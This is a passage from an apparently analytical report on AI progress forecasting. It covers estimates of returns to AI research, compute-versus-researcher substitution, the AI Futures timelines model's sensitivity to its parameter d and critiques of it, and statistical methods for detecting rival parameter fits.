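The software data are also an imperfect match for the question, because the threshold of 1 applies to the efficiency of running AI researchers, while the computer-vision figure measures training efficiency and the reinforcement-learning figure measures how much experience a system needs. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess estimate because chess has the best data. It does not regard the results as strong evidence that software alone could drive an explosion.

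### Newer estimates

More recent work has mostly kept the ratio method and looked for better estimates of the growth rates. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists 2025 estimates by Eth and Davidson, by Davidson and Houlden, and by Ho and Whitfill, alongside a new one.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | Not given | 1 to 4 |
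| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Tadepalli estimates r by dividing annual growth in efficiency (0.92) by annual growth in laboratory staff (0.86), both on a logarithmic scale. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four sources, with half the weight on falling prices for running AI models and a sixth on each of the others. Used alone, the four sources would give values of r of about 1.4, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.1.

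The lowest figure comes from a study that retrained older AI designs and separated improvements that help at every scale from those that help mainly large models. The figure counts only the first kind. Whether to include the second depends on how one defines efficiency, and more data of the same kind would not settle that.

Tadepalli's interval largely leaves out this disagreement, because its width comes from averaging the four sources' error bars without adding the distance between their central values. The simulation therefore almost never draws a rate as low as the lowest source's estimate, even though that source gets a sixth of the weight. Treating the four as competing possibilities would lower the bottom of the interval from 0.45 to roughly 0.07. The share of draws with r above 1 would only rise from 56% to about 57%, because the other three sources would then keep their full, higher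 values.

The estimate of r also depends on what counts as research input. If the compute used for experiments is counted alongside staff, total input grows at about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and r falls from 1.07 to 0.80. Both choices are defensible, but they put r on opposite sides of the threshold.

Tadepalli also argues that even if efficiency grows fast, AI must quickly take over the remaining human tasks, or those tasks will hold back the rest. This second condition has a central value of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and its threshold is also 1. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulated cases. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, and finds that uncertainty about efficiency growth matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

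Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three quantities: the return to research, the effect of more capable AI on research effort, and the effect of efficiency on capability. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1. They set the return to research at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research input have grown roughly threefold a year. They estimate that each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

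Cunningham and colleagues start from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them and estimate that the actual increase is about 9%. They conclude that AI progress is probably not self-accelerating at present, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

This conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. If r were 1.7 instead of 1, the required increase would fall to 9%, the same as their estimate. One measurement they cite shows algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold per year. With threefold growth in research input, that implies an r of 2.1 and a required increase of 7%. The 9% estimate is also rough, so the gap between 9% and 15% is not strong evidence that the threshold is still out of reach.

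### Can researchers replace compute?

These estimates all combine research inputs into one number, but an AI laboratory needs both researchers to think of ideas and compute to test them. If AI supplied unlimited researchers while compute stayed fixed, a shortage of experiments might stop progress from accelerating. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily one input can replace the other in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

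The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily laboratories can substitute compute for researchers. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute and laboratories respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. A value of 0 means the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions.

Suppose compute and researchers have equal weight and a laboratory gets 100 times as many researchers with the same compute. Its effective research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2 and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and adding more researchers could never take it past double.

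The value of σ therefore decides whether r is the right quantity to look at. In the notation used here, Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion with fixed compute are:

| Substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | r above 1 divided by the weight on researchers |
| σ below 1 | β below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible because it would allow an explosion even with a constant number of human researchers. So if σ is below 1, even a precise estimate of r well above 1 would not make a software explosion likely.

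The dataset has 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The basic version of the model uses total research compute as its input. The estimate of σ comes from regressing compute per employee on the price of labour relative to compute.

A second version counts experiments instead. It assumes that as the largest AI models grow, useful experiments must get larger too, so a given amount of research compute allows fewer of them. This adds the compute used to train each firm's models as an explanatory variable.

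| Input | Estimate of σ | Standard error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same 27 observations therefore suggest either that researchers can easily replace compute or that they cannot replace it at all, depending on the version of the model. In the research-compute version, an r slightly above 1 could produce an explosion, while in the experiments version, AI researchers would soon run out of experiments to learn from.

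The higher R² is a poor reason to prefer the experiments version. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they set it at one third of each firm's training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the regression, which would produce a close fit even if the theory were wrong. The same assumption makes the number of experiments constant over time, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate of σ for experiments could be badly wrong as a result.

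There is also evidence against the version based on research compute. If it were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to −0.10. However, training compute rose steadily while compute became cheaper, and the two trends are hard to separate with so few observations. American productivity data pose the same difficulty for λ and β.

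Whitfill and Wu checked both results in several ways. Restricting the data to 2020 and later lowered the research-compute estimate to 1.49, and using only DeepMind's data gave 2.30. They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but calculating compute prices differently gave 0.89, which is below the threshold. The estimates for experiments were near zero or negative in every check.

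They also list weaknesses in the data. The headcounts include staff who do no research, many wages are estimates from job postings and salary websites, and firms may choose their staff and compute for reasons the model omits. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, far from the assumed ratio of one to three. A constant error in that ratio would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time would.

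Even if the experiments version is right, better research methods could reduce the compute bottleneck. A laboratory that can reliably predict large-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu assume this advantage stays fixed. If AI researchers kept finding ways to learn from smaller experiments, the supply of useful experiments could grow without more compute.

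Whitfill and Wu contributed to the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Tadepalli leaves compute for experiments out of the model, so the 49% figure does not include the risk that this compute becomes a bottleneck.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. This would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour in place of extra staff. It would be cheaper still for a laboratory to ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Such experiments could also help separate λ from β, because a sudden change in research input affects progress before ideas have had time to get harder to find. In the invented field above, doubling the input would immediately raise growth by 52% if λ is 0.6, and by 23% if it is 0.3.

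## The AI Futures timelines model: a forecast that turns on one weakly measured parameter

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will take over programming at the companies that develop it, and the returns to research effort are one input to that forecast. The group is best known for AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group's forecast starts from METR's time horizons and depends heavily on a parameter called d, which determines how much easier or harder each further doubling of the horizon becomes. Existing measurements barely constrain d, so the group chooses its value mostly by argument.

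### From time horizons to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the model that accompanied AI 2027. The new model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system that could do all of a leading AI company's coding with 5% of the company's compute. The forecast dates for later stages, up to superintelligence, depend on when that milestone is reached.

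The calculation begins with METR's 80% time horizon for the best current AI model and a guess at the horizon an Automated Coder would need. It then converts the number of doublings between the two into effective compute. This is the training compute needed to reach a given performance with the methods of a fixed reference year, so it rises with better methods as well as more chips. Finally, the model projects how fast effective compute will grow. Slower growth in chips and staff would delay the Automated Coder, while AI help with research would bring it forward. The modellers repeat the calculation many times with different parameter values to get a distribution of dates.

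The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of these values are based on data and that the rest, including the required horizon, are intuitive guesses. The AI 2027 model used a somewhat more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder, for which Eli Lifland estimated a required horizon of ten years of human work and a fellow forecaster estimated a month and a half. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the modellers, is still unsure whether one month is enough or whether it would take 100 years.

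### What the parameter d does

If the next doubling of the horizon takes τ tenfold increases in effective compute, the model assumes that the one after it takes dτ, then d²τ, and so on. If d is 1, every doubling is equally hard and the horizon grows exponentially with the number of tenfold increases. If d is below 1, doublings get easier and growth is faster than exponential. If d is above 1, they get harder.

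In a simplified version, effective compute grows at a steady rate, so τ can be a number of months. The time needed for n doublings is then

τ(1 + d + d² + … + d^(n−1)) = τ(1 − d^n)/(1 − d)

or simply nτ if d is 1. The table assumes that the next doubling takes four months. Fourteen doublings would raise a horizon of one hour to about 16,000 hours, or eight working years.

| Months needed | d = 1 | d = 0.92 | d = 0.85 |
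|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 doublings | 20 | 17 | 15 |
| First 14 doublings | 56 | 34 | 24 |
| Endless doublings | Never | 50 | 27 |

The last row follows from the formula. When d is below 1, d^n shrinks toward zero as n grows, and the total approaches τ/(1 − d), here 4/(1 − d) months. After that many months, the horizon would become infinite.

After five doublings, the three cases are only about five months apart. Even this overstates how easily an analyst could distinguish them, because it assumes that the length of the first doubling is known. In practice the analyst has to estimate τ from the same data, and a longer first doubling can offset a smaller d. Suppose the horizon has doubled five times in the past 20 months. All three values of d can reproduce that total:

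| | d = 1 | d = 0.92 | d = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted length of the first doubling, in months | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| First 5 doublings, in months | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Next 9 doublings, in months | 36 | 20 | 12 |

Over those 20 months, the horizons on the three curves never differ by more than a factor of 1.4, which is well within METR's usual error bars for a single AI model. The pairs of τ and d lie on a ridge of nearly equal fit, but they imply very different times to complete the remaining nine doublings.

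The value of d also determines how much the guess about the required horizon matters. If the current horizon is one hour and the next doubling takes four months, raising the required horizon from one month of work to 100 years adds about 41 months to the forecast when d is 1, 16 months when d is 0.92, and less than 7 months when d is 0.85.

### How far it moves the full forecast

The full model is similarly sensitive to d. When one reader changed d from 0.92 to 1 and kept the other defaults, the forecast date of superintelligence moved from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to produce a 2027 scenario, raising d from 0.85 to 1 moved the date from December 2027 to November 2034. METR noted in January 2026 that changing d can shift the forecast for the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on how sharply the growth of time horizons will depart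 from an exponential.

Kokotajlo ran the same kind of test with his own settings. Switching to exponential growth delayed his forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also assumed the recent doubling time of about four months, the forecast moved to 2030, so a faster current trend can make up for most of the delay. He was unsure whether he should have kept the other settings fixed, because someone who expects exponential growth may interpret long horizons differently and so expect an Automated Coder to need a different one. Tests that change d alone show that the parameter matters, but the resulting dates don't all fit the evidence equally well.

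### Why the modellers expect d below 1

The modellers don't base their case mainly on METR's data. Kokotajlo leans against taking the 2024 speed-up as a sign that d is below 1, because progress on other benchmarks sped up too, including some he would not expect to grow faster than exponentially. He thinks a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning is a more likely cause.

Their main argument is that, because METR measures tasks in human time, an AI system that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. To reach an infinite horizon with a finite amount of effective compute, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which Lifland and his colleagues published in late 2025, develops this argument at length.

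One objection is that long tasks offer more chances to make a fatal mistake. If an AI system makes such mistakes at a constant rate r per hour of task length, its chance of success on a task of t hours is e^(−rt), and its 80% horizon is about 0.22/r. Halving r doubles the horizon, which stays finite unless r reaches zero. If r kept falling at a constant percentage rate, the horizon would keep growing exponentially.

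Lifland's answer relies on recovery from mistakes. He imagines human coders working 100 times faster than normal. If a coder has a 2% chance of completing a task in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 87%, provided the attempts are independent and the coder can recognise success. Both conditions are easier to meet for a program with clear tests than for a ten-year project with a vague goal. Lifland considers an infinite horizon substantially more likely than a finite one for a superintelligent system, but does not dismiss a finite one.

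Even if he is right, the argument doesn't determine d. If the next doubling takes four months, a d of 0.99 also leads to an infinite horizon, but only after 33 years. The first 14 doublings would take 52 months, almost as long as under exponential growth. The horizon could also grow exponentially for years and then rise sharply. Lifland accepts that this is conceivable but expects a more gradual change.

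The second argument concerns the skills involved and has more bearing on the timing. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would depend more on planning, dividing up work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another, so Lifland expects later doublings to take less effective compute. He thinks the effect becomes substantial for tasks of weeks to months, based partly on his own experience of programming.

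This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the opposite is also plausible. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) points out that AI models learn from large numbers of examples, and that short tasks have far more examples and tutorials than long ones. Longer tasks could therefore be harder to learn even if they require few new skills.

Lifland tested the formula against his intuition by estimating the relative difficulty of doublings at different horizon lengths before he knew what his estimates implied for d. The estimates suggested that the formula speeds up too much at short horizons compared with long ones. The modellers kept it because they found no better formula that was as simple. They chose a median of 0.92 for d partly because a value such as 0.7 fitted past horizons poorly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends. The data therefore rule out some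 values of d, but the forecast still varies by many years across the remaining range.

### titotal's critique of the earlier model

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, published the critique in June 2025 after examining the code of the AI 2027 model. Each of the two main forecasters had given roughly 40% of the probability to faster-than-exponential growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. In the current notation, d was exactly 0.9, with no uncertainty around it. titotal turned the verbal description into an equation for the horizon h after t months:

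h(t) = h₀·(1 − (1 − d)t/τ)^(log 2/log d)

The bracket reaches zero at t = τ/(1 − d), when the horizon becomes infinite. With the model's initial doubling time of 4.5 months, this happens after 45 months. The starting horizon h₀ has no effect on that date. When another reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

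The modellers reply that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This resolves the paradox, but it also makes the date of the infinite horizon depend entirely on the current doubling time and d, which are both hard to measure. The forecasters' 80% interval for the doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months. If d is 0.9, that interval implies that the horizon becomes infinite after 25 to 90 months.

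titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. One was the AI 2027 formula, which fitted best with d at about 0.92 and a first doubling of 4.6 months. The other also had three adjustable constants and sped up more gently. The fits were almost indistinguishable, but by 2030 the first reached an infinite horizon and the second only a few months. So although the data favour a particular d within the formula, that is weak support for the formula itself. The modellers agree that many curves fit the past and lead to different conclusions.

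The most consequential error that titotal found was in the assumed speed-up of research from AI. When titotal ran the model backwards, it showed AI research in 2022 going at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI assistance. Lifland had intended the benefit from AI (the speed-up minus one) to grow by a constant percentage with each step of progress, but the code applied that growth to the whole speed-up. Halfway from a speed-up of 1.1 to one of 8.5, the code gave their geometric mean, 3.06, while the intended method gave 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87.

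Correcting this mistake alone delayed the median date by nine months. Together with other fixes, some suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, it moved the median in Lifland's version from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The corrected faster-than-exponential curve also fitted past horizons much better. The modellers attribute this largely to luck, since they had not run that test before publishing. The better fit is still some evidence for the curve, but less than a successful prediction would be.

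A second version of the AI 2027 forecast had a similar weakness. It began by fitting an S-curve to scores on METR's RE-Bench. The forecasters assumed a ceiling of 2.0, well above the 1.5 they estimated for the best human. They tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and found little effect on the date when AI would reach 1.5, but with a ceiling of 1.4 AI would never have reached 1.5. When titotal instead estimated the ceiling from the data, the fitted curve had already almost reached that ceiling. The simulation did not use the fitted date directly, because each forecaster had entered a separate judgement. The modellers have since dropped RE-Bench.

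The critique did not change their minds about d. They now think they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more weight than the 45% they say they originally gave it, though they concede that their earlier case for it was underdeveloped.

### New data and changed assumptions

The new model moved the forecast again. With every parameter at Lifland's median and faster-than-exponential growth, the AI 2027 model had reached a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one reached it in December 2031, after a correction in January 2026 that moved its dates slightly later. The AI Futures Project attributes the five-year delay to the following changes:

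| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI with research before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Including compute for experiments | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of the delay came from measured 80% horizons growing more slowly than the old parameters predicted. Most of the rest came from changes to the model, such as accounting for ideas getting harder to find, which the old version had ignored. Comparing only the two dates would therefore exaggerate how far AI had fallen behind the forecast.

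The shift also partly tests the forecasters' judgement. Lifland had distrusted his two earlier models enough to put his personal median at 2030, later than the December 2028 given by the slower one. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. He made the same kind of adjustment to the new model, moving his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data. These adjustments show that he has become more cautious, but their accuracy can't yet be judged because the milestone hasn't arrived.

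Early results were also hard to grade because the doubling time depended on the start date. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The modellers calculate a doubling time of about seven months from Claude's release in February, in line with the long-run trend, or about four months from 1 April, when their simulation started, in line with the faster trend.

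The graph that the forecasters used in public made their forecast even harder to grade. It showed a simplified curve that did not come from the model and, because of a coding error, did not follow the rule in its caption. Readers who compared new results with this curve were therefore not testing the model's forecast. The curve was also higher than the model's central forecast for 2025, so, as the modellers point out, the comparison understated how well the results matched the model.

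### A forecast without d

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents an alternative by Thomas Kwa with 8 parameters instead of 33. Kwa thinks that time horizons are too poorly defined to pin down d, so he leaves both out. His model instead tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = σ(v(log(C·S) − log E))

C is compute and S is software efficiency, so C·S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly that share rises afterward. The median date for 99% automation is in 2032, even though Kwa rules out faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons and assumes that AI never automates all research.

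But v is also hard to measure. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. By the formula, going from 50% to 99% automation requires about 1,000 times as much effective compute at the low end of that range and 240 million times as much at the high end. Kwa assumes that in early 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold. At those rates, the increase would take 2.7 years at the low end and 7.5 years at the high end, not counting any speed-up from automation.

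Both models put their milestones in the early 2030s, but the two forecasts are not independent, because Kwa based his model on the AI Futures one. He describes his parameter values as educated guesses, drawn from other timelines models and from asking around. He also thinks testing his model on past data is probably not feasible, because AI did little of the research before 2025. The main advantage of his model is that researchers can measure how much AI speeds up work today, while d depends on horizons that no AI system has reached.

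### When the forecast is mostly a prior

Any posterior for d would mostly follow the prior, as the one for the singularity date did in the analysis of METR's trend. Leaving d out is also an assumption, because an exponential forecast sets d to exactly 1. A forecaster has to choose a value or range, and can legitimately base it on an argument about skills or superhuman AI. But readers need to know that the value came from an argument, and how much the forecast changes if they reject that argument.

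The AI 2027 model did not meet that standard for d. It used one value with no range, the justification was short, and the charts made the forecast look more empirical than it was. The modellers have since added a notice that the model relies substantially on intuitive judgement. They also gave d a range, and the new model's website lets readers change it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that institutions independent of the forecasters also test influential models of this kind.

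titotal's broader objection is that nobody should base life decisions on a model without strong theoretical or empirical support. The modellers answer that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that a flawed explicit model is better than intuition alone. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a model must match past data, and thinks titotal sometimes asks for too much. A close match is a useful test, and titotal's version of it exposed a serious bug. It cannot settle the value of d, however, because curves with very different futures pass it.

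A reader can accept the rest of the model and still reject this prior. *The practical value of flawed models*, which praises titotal's critique, sets the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to roughly zero. Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate AI's effect on programmers' productivity than time horizons, if a good study measured that effect every six months. He says he would at least re-estimate his parameters once such a trend existed, and might rebuild the model around it.

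## Testing whether a fit has rivals

In several of these cases, outsiders found the rival fits only after people had started using the forecast. An analyst can look for rivals beforehand with standard tests, many of which biologists developed for models with too many parameters for their data. No single test finds every kind of rival. The table lists the tests in a workable order.

| Test | What it detects | What it can miss | Cost |
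|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale and check convergence | Searches that stopped early | Other optima | A few refits |
| Multi-start | Separate optima | Optima that few starting points lead to | Hundreds of fits |
| Profile likelihood | Ridges and lopsided uncertainty | Peaks that the refits never reach | About 20 refits per parameter, times the number of starts |
| Curvature matrix | Ridges, and which parameters trade off | Other peaks | One matrix calculation |
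| Several posterior chains | Peaks in which different chains settle | Peaks that no chain reaches | Often many thousands of likelihood evaluations per chain |
| Simulated data | Methods that fail to recover a known answer | A wrong formula | The whole analysis, repeated hundreds of times |
| Residuals and predictive checks | A formula that does not match the data | Rivals that match equally well | Little, once the fits exist |
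| Holding out the latest data | Fits that forecast badly | Changes after the last observation | One full refit per cut-off date |

### An example with two peaks

Suppose two studies estimate how fast a capability index grows. One finds 10 points a year and the other 20. Their errors follow a Cauchy distribution of scale 3, which is bell-shaped in the middle but produces very large errors far more often than a normal distribution. The likelihood of a true growth rate m is then proportional to

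1 / ([9 + (m − 10)²]·[9 + (m − 20)²])

Writing u for m − 15 turns the product in the denominator into

Q(u) = u⁴ − 32u² + 1156

The likelihood is highest where Q is lowest. The slope of Q, 4u(u² − 16), is zero at u = −4, 0 and 4. Q is 900 at u = −4 and 4, and 1,156 at u = 0, so the likelihood has equal peaks at 11 and 19 points a year. Between them, at 15, it falls to 900/1,156, or 78%, of its peak.

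With normal errors of equal size, the likelihood would have a single peak at 15. With Cauchy errors, one study could plausibly be far off, so there is a peak close to each estimate, with the other estimate as an outlier. For two estimates a distance 2a apart with Cauchy errors of scale s, the likelihood has two peaks when a is larger than s, each √(a² − s²) from the midpoint. *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* (Yao, Vehtari and Gelman, 2020) discusses an older example with the same formula for s = 1.

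A hill-climbing optimiser returns 11 if it starts below 15 and 19 if it starts above 15. Most software then calculates a standard error from the curvature of the log-likelihood at the value returned. At u = 4 the second derivative of log Q is (12 × 16 − 64)/900, or 0.142, so the standard error is 1/√0.142 = 2.65. The usual 95% interval is 19 ± 1.96 × 2.65, or about 13.8 to 24.2, which excludes 11 even though 11 fits the data exactly as well as 19.

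### Finishing the search

Before looking for rivals, the analyst needs to know that each search ends at an optimum. Rescaling the parameters makes this more likely. If one constant is in the hundreds and another is around 0.3, a step that suits one is far too large or too small for the other, and progress may be so slow that the stopping rule ends the search before it converges. Searching over the logarithms of positive parameters usually brings them to similar sizes.

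A simple check is to restart the optimiser from its end point with a much stricter tolerance. If the fit moves noticeably, the search had not finished. The analyst should also record why each run ended. *1100 synthetic benchmark problems for dynamic modeling of cellular processes* distinguishes runs that crash, runs that meet the convergence rule and runs that hit the step limit. Only runs that meet the rule are candidates for an optimum, and if the rule is loose, some of them may be unfinished.

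Unfinished optimisation runs can look like rival optima. *mfapy*, a paper about software for modelling metabolism, reports searches from 1,000 random starting points. Of these, 106 had reached an acceptable fit after 200,000 steps of the final optimiser, and 359 had after a million. As the searches continued, the estimate of one important reaction rate converged to a single value. An analyst who stopped early would have reported a wide range of values that the data did not support.

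A slope near zero is not enough to confirm a peak. In the two-peak example, an optimiser that starts at exactly 15 finds no slope and stops there, at the least likely value between the peaks. Checking the sign of the curvature reveals the mistake. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* describes two other warning signs. A parameter that ends at the edge of its allowed range often means the range is badly chosen, and a parameter with no influence on the likelihood ends at a more or less random value.

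### Comparing many starting points

Multi-start runs the optimiser from points spread over the whole allowed range. It is still needed when every run converges, because runs can converge to different scores. In *Robust and efficient parameter estimation in dynamic models of biological systems*, about 97% of 10,000 searches on a model of a biological oscillator converged, but their final scores ranged over several orders of magnitude.

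The number of random starts needed depends on the percentage that lead to the rival, which the analyst does not know in advance. If 1% do, 100 starts miss it 37% of the time and 300 miss it 5% of the time. *Ten simple rules* suggests plotting the best score found so far against the number of starts and adding more until it levels off. This helps find a better fit, but it can't reveal an equally good one. In the two-peak example, the plot is flat from the first start because both peaks have the same height.

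The analyst therefore has to keep every end point, not only the best. Sorting them by score gives a waterfall plot, in which runs that reached the same score form a flat step. *Hierarchical optimization for the efficient parametrization of ODE models* used such plots to count the runs that came close to the best score. On average, 29.3% of runs did so with a method that solved for some parameters exactly, against 18.4% with the standard method. Variable projection, which Czech and colleagues applied to scaling laws, also solves for some parameters exactly. When the percentage is low, a few dozen starts are too few, though the best fit may still be right.

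A flat step can also be misleading, because the runs may have all reached one point or may have stopped at different places along a ridge. *Systematic calibration of a cell signaling network model* describes ridges as the likelier explanation in its own case. Comparing the runs' parameter values distinguishes the two possibilities.

The final step is to group the good end points by forecast. Li and colleagues do this automatically. They calculate what each local fit predicts for the large training runs of interest, with an error band, and group fits whose predictions are nearly the same. They then keep the fit in each group with the smallest error on the data. Two fits with very different constants but the same forecast therefore count as one, which is right if only the forecast matters. In the two-peak example, the groups stay separate because growth rates of 11 and 19 points a year lead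 to gains of 22 and 38 points over two years.

Multi-start never proves that the list of optima is complete. Branch and bound can, for formulas simple enough to allow it.

### Profile likelihoods

To draw a profile likelihood, the analyst fixes one parameter at a series of values and refits the others at each value. *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework* (2023) typically uses 20 values per parameter. Profiling all five parameters of a scaling law this way takes 100 refits, or 5,000 searches if each refit has 50 starting points.

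*Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology* describes three typical shapes:

- A completely flat profile means that the parameter is exactly non-identifiable.
- A profile that falls and then levels off means that the data set a limit on one side only, or on neither.
- A profile that falls steeply on both sides gives a finite interval.

When the data stop before an effect is complete, they often limit a parameter on only one side. In *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022), the upper limit for the size at which cells in a tumour's core begin to die was just the largest tumour observed. If an S-curve is fitted before growth has slowed, the data instead give its ceiling a lower limit but no upper one.

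Profiles also show which parameters are involved in a ridge. *On near-redundancy and identifiability of parametric hazard regression models under censoring* (2023) recommends checking each parameter in turn for an interval that is infinite in either direction. Refitting the other parameters at each value of the one being checked shows how they compensate for changes in it.

The usual 95% interval contains every value whose profile log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. This threshold is half of 3.84, which is 1.96 squared and the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The interval follows the actual shape of the log-likelihood curve, and if that shape is a parabola, it is the same interval as one calculated from the standard error. Wieland and colleagues point out that the interval can be lopsided and that it doesn't change if the analyst rewrites the formula,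 for instance in terms of log A instead of A.

The two-peak example has only one parameter, so its profile is the log-likelihood itself. The log-likelihood falls by 1.92 when Q rises from 900 to 900 × e^1.92, or about 6,140. Solving u⁴ − 32u² + 1156 = 6,140 gives u = ±9.4, so the interval runs from 5.6 to 24.4. Its upper end is almost the same as that of the curvature-based interval, but its lower end is about 8 points lower, and it contains both peaks. With eight estimates of each value instead of one, the dip at 15 would be 2.0 below the peaks, and the interval would split in two. *Optimal experimental design for parameter estimation in the presence of observation noise* (2025) calls a parameter practically identifiable only if its profile has a single peak and a finite interval, so this parameter is not practically identifiable in either case.

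The threshold of 1.92 is an approximation that improves with the amount of data. Tönsing, Steiert and colleagues (2023), in *Likelihood-ratio test statistic for the finite-sample case*, warn that nonlinear models in biology often have too little data for it, and the same is true of most AI trends. It fails in other situations too:

- The true value is at the edge of the allowed range, such as a loss floor of zero.
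- The parameter has no meaning if the simpler model is right, as with a break date.
- The observations depend on one another, as successive models from one laboratory do.
- The analyst applies it to several parameters at once. The threshold for three is 3.91.
- The score is not a log-likelihood. A drop of 1.92 in an averaged Huber loss has no statistical meaning until the analyst converts the loss.

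Profiles can also miss peaks. To save time, software often starts each refit from the solution at the neighbouring value, so the whole profile may follow one family of fits while a better family exists elsewhere. Running each refit from several starting points reduces this risk.

### Curvature and ridges

The curvature matrix, or Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the log-likelihood at the best fit. The eigenvalues of the negative Hessian measure how sharply the log-likelihood falls in different directions. A large eigenvalue means that the data tightly constrain a combination of parameters. A very small one indicates a ridge, along which the parameters can change together with little effect on the fit, and the matching eigenvector gives the trade-off between them. An eigenvalue of zero suggests exact non-identifiability, and a negative one means that the optimiser has not reached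 a peak.

Curves A and B, the invented scaling laws at the start, illustrate this. Suppose a laboratory has runs at x = 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 that follow curve A, with errors of about 0.03 in the loss. If the analyst measures changes in each constant relative to its value, the eigenvalues are about 31,000, 1,700 and 36. Along the flattest direction, when the exponent rises by 10%, the floor rises by about 5% and the constant A falls by about 5%. One standard error in that direction changes the exponent by 13%.

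Curve B is almost exactly in that direction from curve A. Its exponent is 17% lower, its floor is 10% lower, and its parameter A is 10% higher. An analyst who had found only curve A could have predicted from the matrix that something like curve B would fit nearly as well. The calculation takes a fraction of a second, so analysts have little reason to leave it out.

The eigenvalues depend on the units of the parameters, which is another reason to rescale the parameters. The matrix also describes only the immediate neighbourhood of one fit, so if a ridge bends, a straight line along the eigenvector soon leaves it. According to Wieland and colleagues, intervals based on curvature can be wider or narrower than those from profiles. In the two-peak example, the curvature interval is narrower and misses a peak only eight points away.

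### Why a bootstrap can stay in one peak

To save time, analysts often start every bootstrap refit at the original best fit. If two distinct sets of parameter values fit the data well, each refit then tends to return to the set where it started.

Suppose there are 200 estimates of 10 and 200 of 20, with the same errors as before. The peaks are still at 11 and 19. The proportion of 20s in a typical resample differs from half by a few percentage points, which raises one peak and lowers the other. The peak near 19 disappears only when fewer than about 41% of the resampled estimates are 20s, which happens about once in 5,000 resamples. Almost every refit that starts at 19 therefore stays nearby, and the bootstrap gives a narrow interval around 19. If each refit started on both sides of 15 and kept the better result, about half would end near 11.

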